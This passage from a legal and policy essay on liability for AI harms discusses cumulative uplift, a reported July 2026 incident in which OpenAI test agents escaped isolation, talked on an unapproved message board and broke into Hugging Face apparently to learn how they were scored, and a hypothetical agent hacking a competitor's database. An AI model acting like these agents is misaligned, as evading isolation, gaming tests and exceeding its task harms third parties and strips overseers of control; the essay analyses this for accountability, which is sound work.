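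The prospect of competition can also hide a large increase in danger. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, each can truthfully call its own uplift small, although together they have added ten points. A regulator should therefore compare new models with the tools that existed at some fixed date. A court deciding what one company owes should consider the alternatives the attacker actually had on the day of the attack, not predictions about what rivals were going to release.

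### When nobody chose the harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack without any criminal asking them to, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

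Since this wasn't misuse, the arguments about passing responsibility upstream hardly apply. OpenAI had trained the agents, set their task and run them, so it was the developer, deployer and user at once. It had no customer whose free choice could come between its conduct and the harm.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI may be able to show that its precautions were reasonable when it ran the test. It would have more trouble arguing that the agents' behaviour was too strange to foresee. Blycha and colleagues treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk its operator should expect, and Abungu's argument about opaque designs supports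 the same conclusion.

Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California statute also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't establish that anyone was careless, so the dispute may still depend on Hand's comparison of the cost of better isolation with the danger of letting the agents out. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which is also one of Weil's terms for a near miss. Under Weil's proposal, a court could make the company pay for the larger disaster that the break-in suggested was possible.

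Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer is involved. Suppose a small business asks an agent for a report on its market, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get the figures. The customer wanted nothing unlawful and had no reason to expect a crime. The company that operates the agent gave it internet access, and the developer trained it to pursue goals persistently. The Hawley–Murphy bill that Graham describes would cover both companies.

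That is sensible for compensation, because both companies are in a much better position than the customer to prevent the break-in. A criminal conviction should still require proof that a company knew of the danger. Such proof will be easier to find after July 2026, because no large developer can plausibly claim it has never heard of agents breaking into another company's computers.
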